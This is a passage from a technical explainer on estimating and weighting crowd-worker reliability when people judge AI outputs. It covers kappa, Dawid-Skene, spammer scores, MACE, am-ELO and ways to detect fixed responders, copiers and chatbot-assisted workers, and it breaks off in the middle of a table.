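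A rule that removes everyone with a kappa of zero or less treats a worker who guesses and a worker who reversed the scale alike, which discards useful information. Suppose three workers judge each pair and two of them are right 80% of the time. If the third reversed the scale and is right 30% of the time, a simple majority vote is right on 74% of pairs. Dropping the third worker and breaking ties with a coin raises that to 80%, and keeping the third worker with a weight of −0.85 raises it to 86%. If the third worker is a guesser, all three methods give 80%.

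### Using kappa as the weight

The last column of the table shows that twice kappa is close to the best weight unless the worker is very accurate. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a team can use kappa itself. It can also use a worker's average kappa with peers, which is proportional to kappa with the true label as long as everyone's peers are about equally good.

Kappa is also safer than the logarithm when workers judge few items. A guesser who judges five items gets them all right one time in 32, and the logarithm turns that estimated accuracy of 100% into an infinite weight. When data are scarce, Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, therefore use the estimated accuracy minus one half, which is half of kappa if the labels are balanced. But this rule cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding worker.

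Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, tested kappa-weighted voting on replies from online debates. Twenty-five MTurk workers judged whether each of 600 replies was sarcastic. Each worker's vote was weighted by their average kappa with every other worker who had judged at least ten of the same replies. The researchers compared this with a simple majority vote and two more complex methods, and found no clear advantage for any method. On 400 ambiguous replies, all the methods were within two percentage points of each other with 23 votes per reply.

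The test could hardly have shown a benefit from weighting. For the ambiguous replies, the reference labels came from applying one of the competing methods to the same votes, so the methods were bound to agree with them. The workers were also too similar for weighting to matter much. Most got about two-thirds of the clear-cut replies right, and the kappa method gave few of them a very high or very low score. Swanson and colleagues point out that unreliable peers also reduce a good worker's weight by lowering the worker's kappa.

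### The Dawid-Skene model

These weights require an accuracy for each worker, but the team does not know the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several observers may classify the same patient and nobody knows the true category. Their model gives each worker a table of error rates, with a row for each true label and a column for each answer. The estimation loop, called expectation-maximisation or EM, works like this:

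1. Take the majority vote as a provisional true label for each item.
2. Estimate how common each true label is, and fill in each worker's table by counting how often they gave each answer to items with each true label.
3. For each item and each possible true label, multiply the label's frequency by the probability, according to the tables, that the workers would give the answers they gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They are now the probabilities of the possible true labels.
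4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities as fractional counts until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose workers A, B and C all judge the same 100 chatbot pairs. They all agree on 44 pairs. C disagrees with the other two on 30, B on 14 and A on 12. We would expect these counts if A, B and C were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. For simplicity, assume that the labels are equally common and give each worker a single accuracy instead of a full table.

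In step 2, A matches the majority on 88 pairs, B on 86 and C on 70. C's score is too high because the majority includes C's own vote. On the 12 pairs where A disagrees with both B and C, step 3 calculates the odds that B and C are right as (0.86/0.14) × (0.70/0.30) / (0.88/0.12), or about 1.95 to 1, so A has a 34% chance of being right. On the next pass, step 2 counts each of these pairs as 0.34 of a correct answer for A and 0.66 for each of B and C.

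| Accuracy estimates | A | B | C | Chance that A is right against both B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 88% | 86% | 70% | 34% |
| After 1 round | 86% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| After 5 rounds | 87% | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| At convergence | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The loop ends up giving A's answer even when the other two workers both disagree with it. A is right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the majority. After five rounds, the estimates for A and B move by only about a tenth of a percentage point per round, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

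In this example, the model gives A more weight than B only because A agreed with C on 58 pairs and B agreed with C on 56. Chance could easily reverse a gap of two pairs, and the model would then give B more weight. Real studies need many more judgments, or more workers per item, before such differences mean much.

The full table of error rates is useful when workers make one kind of mistake more than another. Suppose a worker who checks summaries for errors catches half of the bad summaries and wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. An objection then has a weight of log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30, and an approval has a weight of log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. Weighting by a single kappa value would treat both votes equally. A random guesser or a worker who always gives the same answer has identical rows in this table, so their answers multiply every label's probability by the same factor and don't affect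 the result.

### The spammer score

Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, turn the error table into one number per worker. For two labels, 1 and 0, sensitivity is the share of true 1s that the worker labels 1, and specificity is the share of true 0s that the worker labels 0. A worker who pays no attention to the items answers 1 equally often in both cases, so sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. The score is

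spammer score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

A worker who guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect worker scores 1. A worker who reverses every label also scores 1, because the score is a square.

This score is zero exactly when the worker's kappa with the true label is zero. Let q be the share of items whose true label is 1, and let X and T be the worker's label and the true label. The mean of XT is q × sensitivity, and the worker's share of 1s is q × sensitivity + (1 − q)(1 − specificity). Therefore

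cov(X, T) = q × sensitivity − q × (q × sensitivity + (1 − q)(1 − specificity))

= q(1 − q)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kappa's numerator is twice this covariance. As long as both labels occur, q(1 − q) is positive, so kappa has the same sign as the expression in brackets and is zero exactly when that expression is zero.

The factor q(1 − q) is also why a dominant label lowers kappa. A worker with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a kappa of 0.80 with the true labels if the labels are balanced, but 0.14 if 99% of the items have the same label. The spammer score is 0.64 in both cases, though it is much harder to estimate in the second.

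Raykar and Yu tested the spammer score on simulated data with 500 items and 30 workers, of whom 10 were good, 10 guessed and 10 reversed the labels. The score ranked all the guessers last, whereas accuracy ranked the workers who reversed labels low. In real data from 39 people identifying birds in 108 images, one person ranked last by accuracy but in the middle by spammer score, because they had mixed up the two species.

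Squaring makes the score unreliable for workers with few items, since luck in either direction raises it. On 20 balanced items, a guesser averages about 0.05, which is more than the true score of 0.04 for an honest worker with a kappa of 0.2. Raykar and Yu therefore recompute the scores on 100 resampled versions of the data and rank workers by the lower end of the 95% interval. Workers with few items have wide intervals, so they rank low even if they are good.

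### MACE and its rivals

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) use a simpler model of a worker in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). On each item, the worker either gives the true label, with a probability called trust, or spams. A spamming worker ignores the item and answers according to a habitual pattern, such as "left" 90% of the time. The program estimates each worker's trust and pattern with EM, starting from 100 random points and keeping the solution that fits best.

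If t is a worker's trust and h is how often they answer 1 when spamming, then sensitivity is t + (1 − t)h and specificity is t + (1 − t)(1 − h). Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is t, so with two labels, trust is the same number that Raykar and Yu square. But trust is a probability, so it cannot be negative, and MACE cannot represent a worker who reversed the scale. At best, it gives them a trust of zero, which discards their votes, while the Dawid-Skene model could flip them.

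MACE's simplicity helps when data are scarce. With five labels, it estimates only five numbers per worker, compared with 20 for the Dawid-Skene model.

Hovy and colleagues compared MACE with average kappa on three public MTurk datasets with known answers. The table shows how strongly workers' scores correlated with the share of items they got right.

| Dataset | Average kappa | MACE, plain | MACE, with priors |
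|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Which event came first? | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Which sense of a word? | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The version with priors assumes that most workers are either trying or not trying. Kappa did worst on word senses, where almost all workers were right almost all the time and agreed on a small number of labels.

With ten workers per item, the majority vote was already accurate, and MACE's better estimates of worker reliability improved the final labels only a little. MACE's labels were 93% accurate on the first dataset and 94% on the second, compared with 90% and 93% for the majority vote. Both methods reached 99% on the third.

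Paun and colleagues compared six models on these three datasets and a fourth from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to each other. The game data were messier, with 294 players of widely varying skill.

| Method | What it assumes about workers | Accuracy, sentence dataset | Accuracy, game dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | all equally good | 90% | 88% |
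| Pooled model | all share one error table | 89% | 87% |
| Dawid-Skene | each has a separate error table | 92% | 94% |
| MACE | each has a trust and a habit | 93% | 93% |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | separate tables, pulled toward the group average | 93% | 89% |

The other two models allow items to differ in difficulty, but the game data were too sparse to fit them. On the word-sense and event datasets, the choice of method made almost no difference.

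Pulling each worker's estimated reliability toward the group average, as a hierarchical model does, helps when individuals have little data. On the small word-sense dataset, the standard Dawid-Skene model predicted held-out answers worse than even the pooled model because it had fitted noise in individual workers' tables. The hierarchical version avoided this, but it did much worse than the standard model on the game data. Paun and colleagues suggest that this was because the players formed two groups, a few very good ones and many poor ones, with hardly anyone near the average. A crowdsourced study with a distinct group of guessers may have the same problem.

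### Ratings on a scale

For ratings, the counterpart of the log-odds weight is precision, 1 divided by the variance of a worker's noise. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, used it to replace a quality check that they found too strict. In the Conference on Machine Translation's annual evaluation, MTurk workers rated translations from 0 to 100. Each set of 100 translations included 10 that the organisers had deliberately damaged. To pass the check, a worker had to rate the damaged translations significantly lower than the originals, at the 0.05 level, and rate repeated translations consistently.

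Ten pairs are too few for such a test. About a third of the workers whose ratings correlated above 0.6 with the reference scores failed it. On the Turkish-to-English data from 2016, 68% of the 256 workers failed. The organisers still paid most of those who failed but did not use their ratings.

Mathur and colleagues kept all the workers and modelled each rating as the translation's quality plus the worker's strictness or leniency plus noise, with a separate noise level for each worker. They also built in the assumption that damaged translations are worse than the originals. With five workers per translation, the model's quality estimates correlated at 0.72 with the reference, against 0.65 for the average of standardised ratings. The reference was itself an average, taken over 15 workers who had passed the check, which if anything favours the averaging method.

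Weighting by precision does not reduce guessers' influence as fully as the log-odds weight does. If quality and noise contribute equally to the variance of honest workers' ratings, a guesser whose ratings vary as much as theirs gets about a third of an honest worker's weight. A fixed responder can get as much weight as an honest worker, because the model's term for strictness or leniency absorbs the constant rating and leaves little noise. Mathur and colleagues found one worker who had given 0 to every translation in one set and mostly 100 elsewhere, and their model did not capture this behaviour. A better model would also estimate how strongly each worker's ratings follow quality, allowing for no relationship at all.

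### Models that rank the systems directly

Teams that compare AI systems care more about the ranking than about individual labels. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) fits a Dawid-Skene model and then scores each system by the average expected quality of its outputs, instead of choosing a single label for each one. An output with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.6 points instead of 1.

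They tested how much rankings change when only a random subset of the workers does the judging. In the dataset with the most disagreement between workers, 65 people compared answers from six chatbots from 2023, with about seven judgments per answer. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.26 with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid-Skene labels and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all the workers included, the three methods ranked the chatbots in the same order.

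The improvement is real but small, and it may partly reflect how the study prepared the data. Workers compared two answers at a time, and the study converted each win, tie or loss into a grade for the individual answer. An answer that beat a weaker one and lost to a stronger one would therefore get conflicting grades, and workers would appear to disagree about it even if they all judged perfectly.

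In simulations where the true quality was known, Dawid-Skene labels gave more accurate system scores than STABLEVAL in every setting. STABLEVAL beat majority voting when many workers were adversarial, with a mean squared error of 0.0055 against 0.0084 at 40% adversarial workers. With only three labels per item, STABLEVAL did worse than majority voting, at 0.0057 against 0.0048. Even with 40% adversarial workers, majority voting put 98.8% of system pairs in the right order, because errors on individual items largely average out.

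In public chatbot arenas, no two visitors judge the same item, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, compare each person's votes with the overall ranking instead. Arenas often use Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict the chance that one chatbot beats another from the difference in their ratings. The new model multiplies that difference by an ability θ for each voter:

P(voter prefers chatbot i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(R_i − R_j)))

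R_i and R_j are the chatbots' ratings. A voter with θ = 0 picks each chatbot half the time, whatever the ratings, and one with a negative θ tends to prefer the lower-rated chatbot. The program estimates all the ratings and θ values together. Two voters can be compared even if they have never seen the same prompt, but a low θ can come from either unusual taste or carelessness.

Liu and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena in 2023 and kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. Modelling voters' ability slightly improved predictions of held-out votes, raising the area under the curve from 0.749 to 0.758. This measure is the chance that a vote for a chatbot gets a higher predicted probability than a vote against it.

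They then corrupted the votes of up to half the voters in several ways. With their method, this changed the order of about 30% as many chatbot pairs as with ordinary Elo, except when the corrupted votes were all ties, which hardly affected any method. Nearly all the corrupted voters had a θ below zero, and a threshold at zero identified them with about 90% accuracy.

That accuracy would not hold for guessers. The "random" condition changed every vote for one chatbot to either a tie or a vote for the other. This partly reversed the voters' choices, which explains their negative abilities. A real guesser's estimated θ is as likely to be above zero as below it, so the same threshold would miss about half of guessers, as a kappa threshold of zero does. Their votes would still do little harm, because a θ near zero gives them little influence on the ratings.

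### Where the models break

All these models estimate reliability poorly for workers who judged only a few items. A simple remedy is to add imaginary items to each worker's record. If the group averages 80% accuracy, the team can add five, four right and one wrong. A worker who got five out of five then has an estimated accuracy of 9/10 and a weight of 2.20 instead of infinity. A guesser who got 15 out of 30 has an estimated accuracy of 19/35 and a weight of 0.17, which is small enough to do little harm. Hierarchical models choose the number of imaginary items from the data.

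Bonagiri and colleagues found that weighting can make rankings less stable when there is very little data. On 39 medical summaries from six systems, judged by only two experts, the average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.59 with the weighting method, STABLEVAL, and 0.50 with majority voting. Five of the six systems ranked differently under the two methods.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem because more data does not fix them. The models assume that workers' mistakes are independent given the true label. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule. Shapley and Grofman construct a case with three voters, one of whom is always wrong, though nobody knows which. A unanimous vote in that group is certain to be wrong, so no weighted vote can be the best rule.

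Crowd workers tend to make the same mistakes, which can distort estimates of their reliability. Suppose three of the five workers on every item are accounts that paste the items into the same language model, which is right 80% of the time. The other two are honest and also right 80% of the time. The three accounts always agree and form the majority, so the Dawid-Skene loop estimates their accuracy at 100%. The final labels are then 80% accurate, whereas counting the three accounts as one vote would give about 90%. Restarting the loop from different initial values doesn't help, because treating the three accounts as perfectly accurate fits the answers best.

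A bad starting point can also make the loop take careless workers' answers as the true labels. Suppose three of the five workers always click "left". The majority vote is then "left" on every item, so the loop starts by labelling every item "left" and stays there because the estimated frequency of "right" is zero. Random guessers do less harm because they don't consistently agree with each other. In simulations by Hovy and colleagues, workers who always chose the first label were harder to overcome than workers who chose at random. Random restarts help in the five-worker example because a solution in which the two honest workers track the true label fits the answers better.

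Restarting the model cannot show which of two mirror-image solutions is correct. In a two-way vote, swapping every true label and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p fits the answers equally well. When Liu and colleagues ran their model from five random starting points without any safeguard, two runs produced one ranking of the chatbots and the other three produced its exact reverse. Their safeguard requires the abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are conscientious. If confusing instructions led most workers to reverse the scale, this assumption would lead to the wrong solution.

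A few known answers fix the mirror-image problem. Paun and colleagues used about five known items per label to choose between equivalent solutions, and MACE can hold known answers fixed while it estimates everything else. Known answers do not fix the problem of the three accounts that share a language model. They would lower each account's estimated accuracy from 100% to 80%, but three identical votes, each with a weight of 1.39, would still outweigh two honest ones. The team has to notice that the accounts nearly always give the same answer, including when they are wrong, and count them as one worker.

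## Careless workers who pass and careful workers who are flagged

Kappa, peer correlation and the weighting models all treat agreement with other workers as a sign of care, so they misjudge the careless workers who agree with their peers and the careful workers who don't. Giving each worker more items does not solve this, because it makes the measure of agreement more precise without showing why the worker agrees or disagrees.

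### A test on known spammers

Researchers can rarely check how often screening goes wrong, because they seldom know for certain who was careless and often lose or delete those workers' answers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* considered 22 datasets but could use only two. Most of the others either didn't record who the spammers were or no longer included their answers.

| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
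|---|---|---|
| Task | rate the safety of 350 chatbot items on a three-point scale | answer 16 questions about crowd work on a seven-point scale |
| Workers | 123 | 207 |
| Workers marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

Every worker answered every item. The researchers ranked the workers separately by average kappa with every other worker, by MACE's trust score, and by a worker quality score from the CrowdTruth framework. They then removed the lowest-ranked workers, a few at a time, and compared those removed with the recorded list of spammers.

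CrowdTruth does not correct for chance, so a worker can score well just by choosing popular labels. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. A worker's quality is the product of two scores. The first is the worker's similarity to each peer on the same items, and the second is the worker's similarity to the sum of all the other workers' answers. If seven peers answer "no" and three answer "yes", a "no" has a similarity of 0.92 to the sum and a "yes" has 0.39. Items on which workers disagree count for less, and so do peers with low quality scores. Since the scores depend on each other, the program recalculates them until they settle.

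Accuracy here is the share of workers that a method classified correctly as spammers or not. Removing nobody scores 84.6% on DICES and 80.7% on the survey, because most workers are not spammers. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by the same amount as removing an honest worker lowers it, so a method beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

On DICES, kappa and MACE met that standard until they had removed about 10% of the workers. Accuracy was highest when they removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 4%, which is three to five people. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 spammers would remain. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed at each cut-off were honest.

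Removing more people also changed the results. The researchers compared the average answer to each item after filtering with the average among the people not marked as spammers. On the survey, the two averages stayed close while the methods removed fewer than 5% of workers, but differed more as they removed more. Answers also became less varied, especially under CrowdTruth, because the methods removed people who were far from the average.

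Most of the known spammers had scores in the same range as ordinary workers. The ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer to everything rather than guessing at random. The researchers then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. When the simulated spammers answered at random, kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all detected them well, and kappa did best on DICES. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth never did better than removing no one. MACE found all the fixed responders on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so a fixed responder seemed to be right every time.

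These results come from only two datasets, and one of them is an opinion survey, where honest people have little reason to agree. The spam labels are also judgements, which the datasets' creators based on manual checks, attention checks, metadata and the answers themselves. If they counted repetitive answers as a sign of spam, the finding that recognisable spammers give repetitive answers partly follows from the labelling. Accuracy also gives equal weight to losing an honest worker and keeping a spammer, which may not suit a team deciding whom to pay. Still, the simulated results do not depend on the labels, and they show a real weakness.

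### Why a fixed responder can pass

Raw agreement favours anyone who always picks the commonest answer. Suppose a share p of honest answers are "safe", with p above one half. A worker who always clicks "safe" matches an honest peer on a share p of the items. Two honest workers whose kappa with each other is κ match on p_e + κ(1 − p_e), where p_e = p² + (1 − p)². The fixed responder agrees with honest workers more than they agree with each other when

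κ < (2p − 1) / (2p)

| Share of honest answers that are "safe" | Fixed responder wins if honest kappa is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.44 |

Many subjective tasks have kappas below these values, so ranking workers by raw agreement puts fixed responders near the top.

Distance from peers has the same flaw on rating scales. If honest ratings have variance σ² and any two honest workers correlate at r, the average squared difference between them is 2σ²(1 − r). A worker who gives the average rating to everything has an average squared difference of σ², and so looks better than an honest one whenever r is below 0.5. The TREC pipeline measured squared distance, so it needed a separate score for fixed responders.

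Kappa avoids this flaw, because a fixed responder's kappa is zero. A cutoff rule catches fixed responders only if it flags scores of zero as well as negative ones. A rule that removes the lowest scorers reaches them only after removing everyone with a negative score, including honest workers who were unlucky.

This does not fully explain why kappa failed on the simulated fixed responders in DICES. *Balancing Quality and Variation* attributes the failure to their high agreement, but kappa's chance correction should have cancelled that. A likely cause is how the script handled pairs of fixed responders, whose kappa with each other is undefined. If 19 of 123 workers always click "no", 18 of each one's 122 comparisons are with another fixed responder. A script that counts these pairs as full agreement gives each fixed responder an average kappa of 0.15, which may be higher than that of many honest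 workers on a subjective task. A script that returns a missing value may sort the fixed responders last and never remove them.

The simplest way to catch workers who give every item the same label is to count how often each worker used their most common label. This can also flag honest workers, since a tolerant reader might find 95% of the conversations safe. A few items that almost everyone considers unsafe can tell the two apart, because the tolerant reader will mark them unsafe and a worker who always answers "safe" won't.

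### Why a careful minority can look careless

Suppose four-fifths of the workers comparing chatbots prefer short, direct answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. Labels are balanced and the two tastes lead to the same choice on half of the pairs, so the tastes are statistically unrelated. Careful workers choose the answer that fits their taste 90% of the time. A careless worker with the majority taste reads only one pair in four and guesses on the rest, so their choices fit their taste 60% of the time. Workers make their errors independently.

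| Worker | Kappa with majority-taste peers | Kappa with minority-taste peers | Average kappa | Kappa with own answers on repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority taste | 0.64 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Careful, minority taste | 0 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Careless, majority taste | 0.16 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Guesser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful worker with the minority taste and the careless worker both have a true average kappa of 0.13, so any cut-off on average kappa treats them alike, however many items they label.

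The other columns do distinguish them, because the minority worker agrees strongly with a few people and not at all with the rest, while the careless one agrees weakly with most people. This pattern is visible only when many workers judge the same items, as in DICES. With four peers, the minority worker would on average have fewer than one who shares their taste.

Giving each worker some items twice works however the items are assigned. Careful workers mostly give the same answer both times, whatever their taste, while guessers match their own answers only by chance. A worker who always picks the same label is perfectly consistent, so the team still needs to count how often each worker uses each label. Repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer.

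### Whether to keep the disagreement

A growing group of researchers argues that disagreement between workers is information. People can disagree about whether a joke is offensive because they have different experiences, and a majority label hides this. They may also disagree because an item is ambiguous or because some of them know more than others. For such tasks, these researchers publish every worker's answers and model the whole distribution. On this view, removing people far from the average deletes some of the findings. DICES exists partly to record different groups' views on AI safety, so removing its dissenters would defeat that purpose.

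The usual reply is that careless answers are not opinions. Suppose every honest worker rates an item "unsafe" on a three-point scale and 15% of the workers guess at random. About 10% of the answers will then be something other than "unsafe", and they will look like a minority view that nobody holds. A team that judges its data by variety would therefore rate the data higher with the guessers included.

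The two arguments are compatible if the team decides what it is measuring. In a study of what different people find offensive, a consistent minority belongs in the data. In a study that asks which summary contains a factual error, a worker who applies a different standard is mistaken, even if they are careful. Ranking chatbots by preference lies in between, because the ranking depends on whose preferences count. *Balancing Quality and Variation* recommends removing very few people based on their answers alone and also using other evidence, such as time on task and questions with known answers.

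Even careful workers can be expected to agree little on open-ended questions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, four students compared two chatbots' responses to questions such as how to improve the education system, judging thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style. The students were enthusiastic about the subject and could ask the researchers for clarification, but their average Fleiss's kappa across the 20 combinations of chatbot pair and criterion was only 0.06. When they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, kappa was 0.20 for writing style but about zero for thesis, although GPT-4o was a much stronger model.

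Four people are too few to show how agreement varies in general, but the result is a reason for caution about using a cut-off near zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that filtering by agreement may not be viable for open-ended questions, and that vandals could use such questions to avoid detection because nobody expects agreement on them. They also argue that arbitrary votes are useful evidence, because they can mean that the chatbots are about equally good.

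Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the chatbots instead of their individual votes, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which system is better. The CROWDMOS rule works much the same way, and someone with unusual but consistent taste would fail either check. Zhao and colleagues also propose asking voters for written reasons, which discourages guessing, although a worker can now have a chatbot write the reasons.

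### Peers who agree with each other but not with experts

Strong agreement can be misleading too. The 2021 dataset SummEval contains 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026) compared the two panels' ratings of the 1,600 summaries in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*.

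| Comparison | Range over the four qualities |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker with the average of the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Crowd average with expert average | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Share of variation in crowd averages explained by the system | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Share of variation in expert averages explained by the system | 18% to 34% |

The formula for honest workers gives the first row when any two of them correlate at about 0.49. A typical worker on this panel would therefore pass every correlation cut-off described earlier except P.910's 0.75. But the panel's ratings are no better than guesses for comparing the 16 systems. They contain no detectable information about which system wrote a summary, because chance alone would explain about 0.9% of the variation.

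The article a summary came from explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd ratings, against 6% expected by chance. One explanation in the original SummEval study is that workers let a general impression affect all four ratings, but the crowd's overall averages hardly correlated with the experts' either. Summary length does not explain the crowd ratings, and neither does random noise, since the average of the five workers was highly reliable.

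Narayanan warns against concluding that the workers were bad. They had passed screening, were native English speakers and earned $12 an hour on average. The experts rated the summaries twice, while the crowd workers rated them in a single anonymous round. In their first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see each other's first scores.

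Another possible explanation is that the released file attached the crowd's ratings to the right article but to the wrong one of its 16 summaries. The workers would still agree with each other, and their ratings would still depend on the article, but the link to systems, summary length and expert ratings would nearly disappear. This would fit the finding that the crowd and the experts agreed most on relevance, where the experts' ratings depended most on the article, and least on consistency, where the experts' ratings did not detectably depend on it. Narayanan's checks would not reveal such a mix-up, because they confirm the agreement within each panel, which the mix-up would not change. This explanation is only a conjecture, but if it is right, peer agreement still failed as a check, because it was high despite a serious error in the data.

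A study of recruitment found a similar gap but with much less data. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for MTurk workers who could evaluate summaries reliably:

1. They admitted 200 workers from the United States who had more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.
2. The workers received training and then judged three summaries on six yes/no qualities. The researchers compared the answers with their own and included an attention check. Only 26 workers passed with at most one mistake, and 62 failed the attention check.
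3. Those 26 could then do ten longer tasks, with four summaries each. Twelve finished, at a total cost of about $43 per selected worker.

Eight of the twelve later completed 30 more tasks, which asked how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The selection clearly produced agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 among these eight workers and 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through it.

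On 50 questions from that task, the selected workers' median scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues say is too wide to support any conclusion. About ten independent data points would give an interval this wide, while fifty would give roughly −0.25 to 0.31. GPT-4 correlated with the experts at 0.83 on the same sample, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, so the experts' scores were at least predictable.

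The selected workers also agreed with a group that the researchers recruited separately through a commercial service, CloudResearch. But both groups may have shared a reading of the instructions that differed from the experts', and there is too little data to tell. A team can check for this by having experts judge a random sample of the items and comparing their answers with the crowd's consensus. The sample should include several hundred items, since 50 were too few here.

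### Peers who copy each other or use the same chatbot

Peer agreement is evidence of care only if the peers answer independently. Friends may share their answers, or one person may run several accounts and give the same answers on each. Their perfect agreement can then make honest workers look like outliers.

Assigning items at random instead of in fixed batches makes copying less useful, because two accounts then share only two or three items. But it also prevents the team from comparing individual workers directly.

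Random assignment does not help against workers who paste items into a chatbot, because the chatbot gives similar answers to everyone who asks. These workers can score well just by agreeing with each other. Suppose honest workers have a kappa of 0.36 with each other and the chatbot's kappa with an honest worker is only 0.2, because its taste differs from people's. Workers who use the chatbot always give the same answer, so their kappa with each other is 1. If a share s of the workers use it, the average kappas are

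honest worker: 0.36(1 − s) + 0.2s

chatbot user: 0.2(1 − s) + s

Chatbot users and honest workers score the same when s, the share of workers who use the chatbot, is one-sixth. Above that share, chatbot users score higher, even though the chatbot agrees with people less than people agree with each other. A rule that removes the lowest scorers then removes mostly honest workers, which raises the chatbot users' share of those who remain.

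The survey experiment that flagged 83.7% of MTurk respondents for using a language model suggests that some studies are far past this point, although it had a single small sample. Professional data workers use chatbots too. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's summary of that report, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". The account is based on internal documents and three anonymous contractors, and it gives no rate.

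According to the documents, reviewers look for AI use by watching for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and unusually fast work. The guidance tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They may not use AI themselves, or detection software such as GPTZero, which the guidance calls unreliable. The guidance also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the worker, since that would help workers hide their AI use. This secrecy makes it hard for a worker to challenge a mistaken dismissal.

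Most of these clues need written text, which a worker who clicks "left" or "right" doesn't produce, but identical mistakes can still reveal chatbot users. Suppose an honest worker is wrong on six of 30 items. If errors are independent and everyone is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that another honest worker makes the same six mistakes is 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. Two accounts that copy the same chatbot answers always make the same mistakes. If the right answers are unknown, the team can look for workers who repeatedly cast the same votes against the majority, provided the copiers are not the majority.

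Two workers are more likely to make the same mistakes when items are hard enough to fool everyone or when the workers have similar tastes. The careful minority in the earlier example would also cast many of the same votes against the majority. The team should therefore check for shared internet addresses, similar submission times or implausibly fast answers before treating a suspicious pair as one worker. Workers who use chatbots may vary their prompts or use different models, which makes their answers less alike.

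### Requiring several signals at once

A single weak signal wrongly flags some careful workers and misses some careless ones. Combining signals can reduce both errors. Suppose a study has 180 careful workers and 20 careless ones, and uses three signals that err independently. Each signal has a 5% chance of flagging a careful worker and a 60% chance of flagging a careless one.

| Rule for flagging | Careful workers flagged (of 180) | Careless workers flagged (of 20) |
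|---|---|---|
| One signal, used alone | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Any of the three | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| At least two of the three | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| All three | 0.02 | 4.3 |

Requiring two of the three signals passes fewer careless workers and flags fewer careful ones than using one signal, but the gain depends on how independent the signals are. Average kappa, correlation with the consensus and CrowdTruth quality all measure agreement, so a careful worker with a minority taste fails all three. The second signal should be one that this worker would pass, such as answering repeated items consistently, catching planted mistakes or taking long enough to read the items.

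One of the workers Zhang and colleagues selected had much lower kappas than the others on the ten longer tasks. According to the activity log, this worker usually submitted a task in less time than a person needs to read the article at 130 words per minute. Removing the worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. The worker had passed the training test and the attention check, so those checks did not ensure careful work on the later tasks. Speed alone was a poor filter, though. Of the 276 unselected workers, only 25 spent long enough reading and completed at least three tasks, and their agreement was no higher.

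*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used four signals. For optional extra credit, 459 university students and graduates rated 2,000 AI-generated videos on how well they followed the laws of physics. Each person rated about 13 videos on five to seven questions, using a scale from 1 to 5, and each video got about three ratings per question.

| Signal | What counted as suspicious |
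|---|---|
| Constant scores | a standard deviation of 0, or below 0.3, over all the person's ratings |
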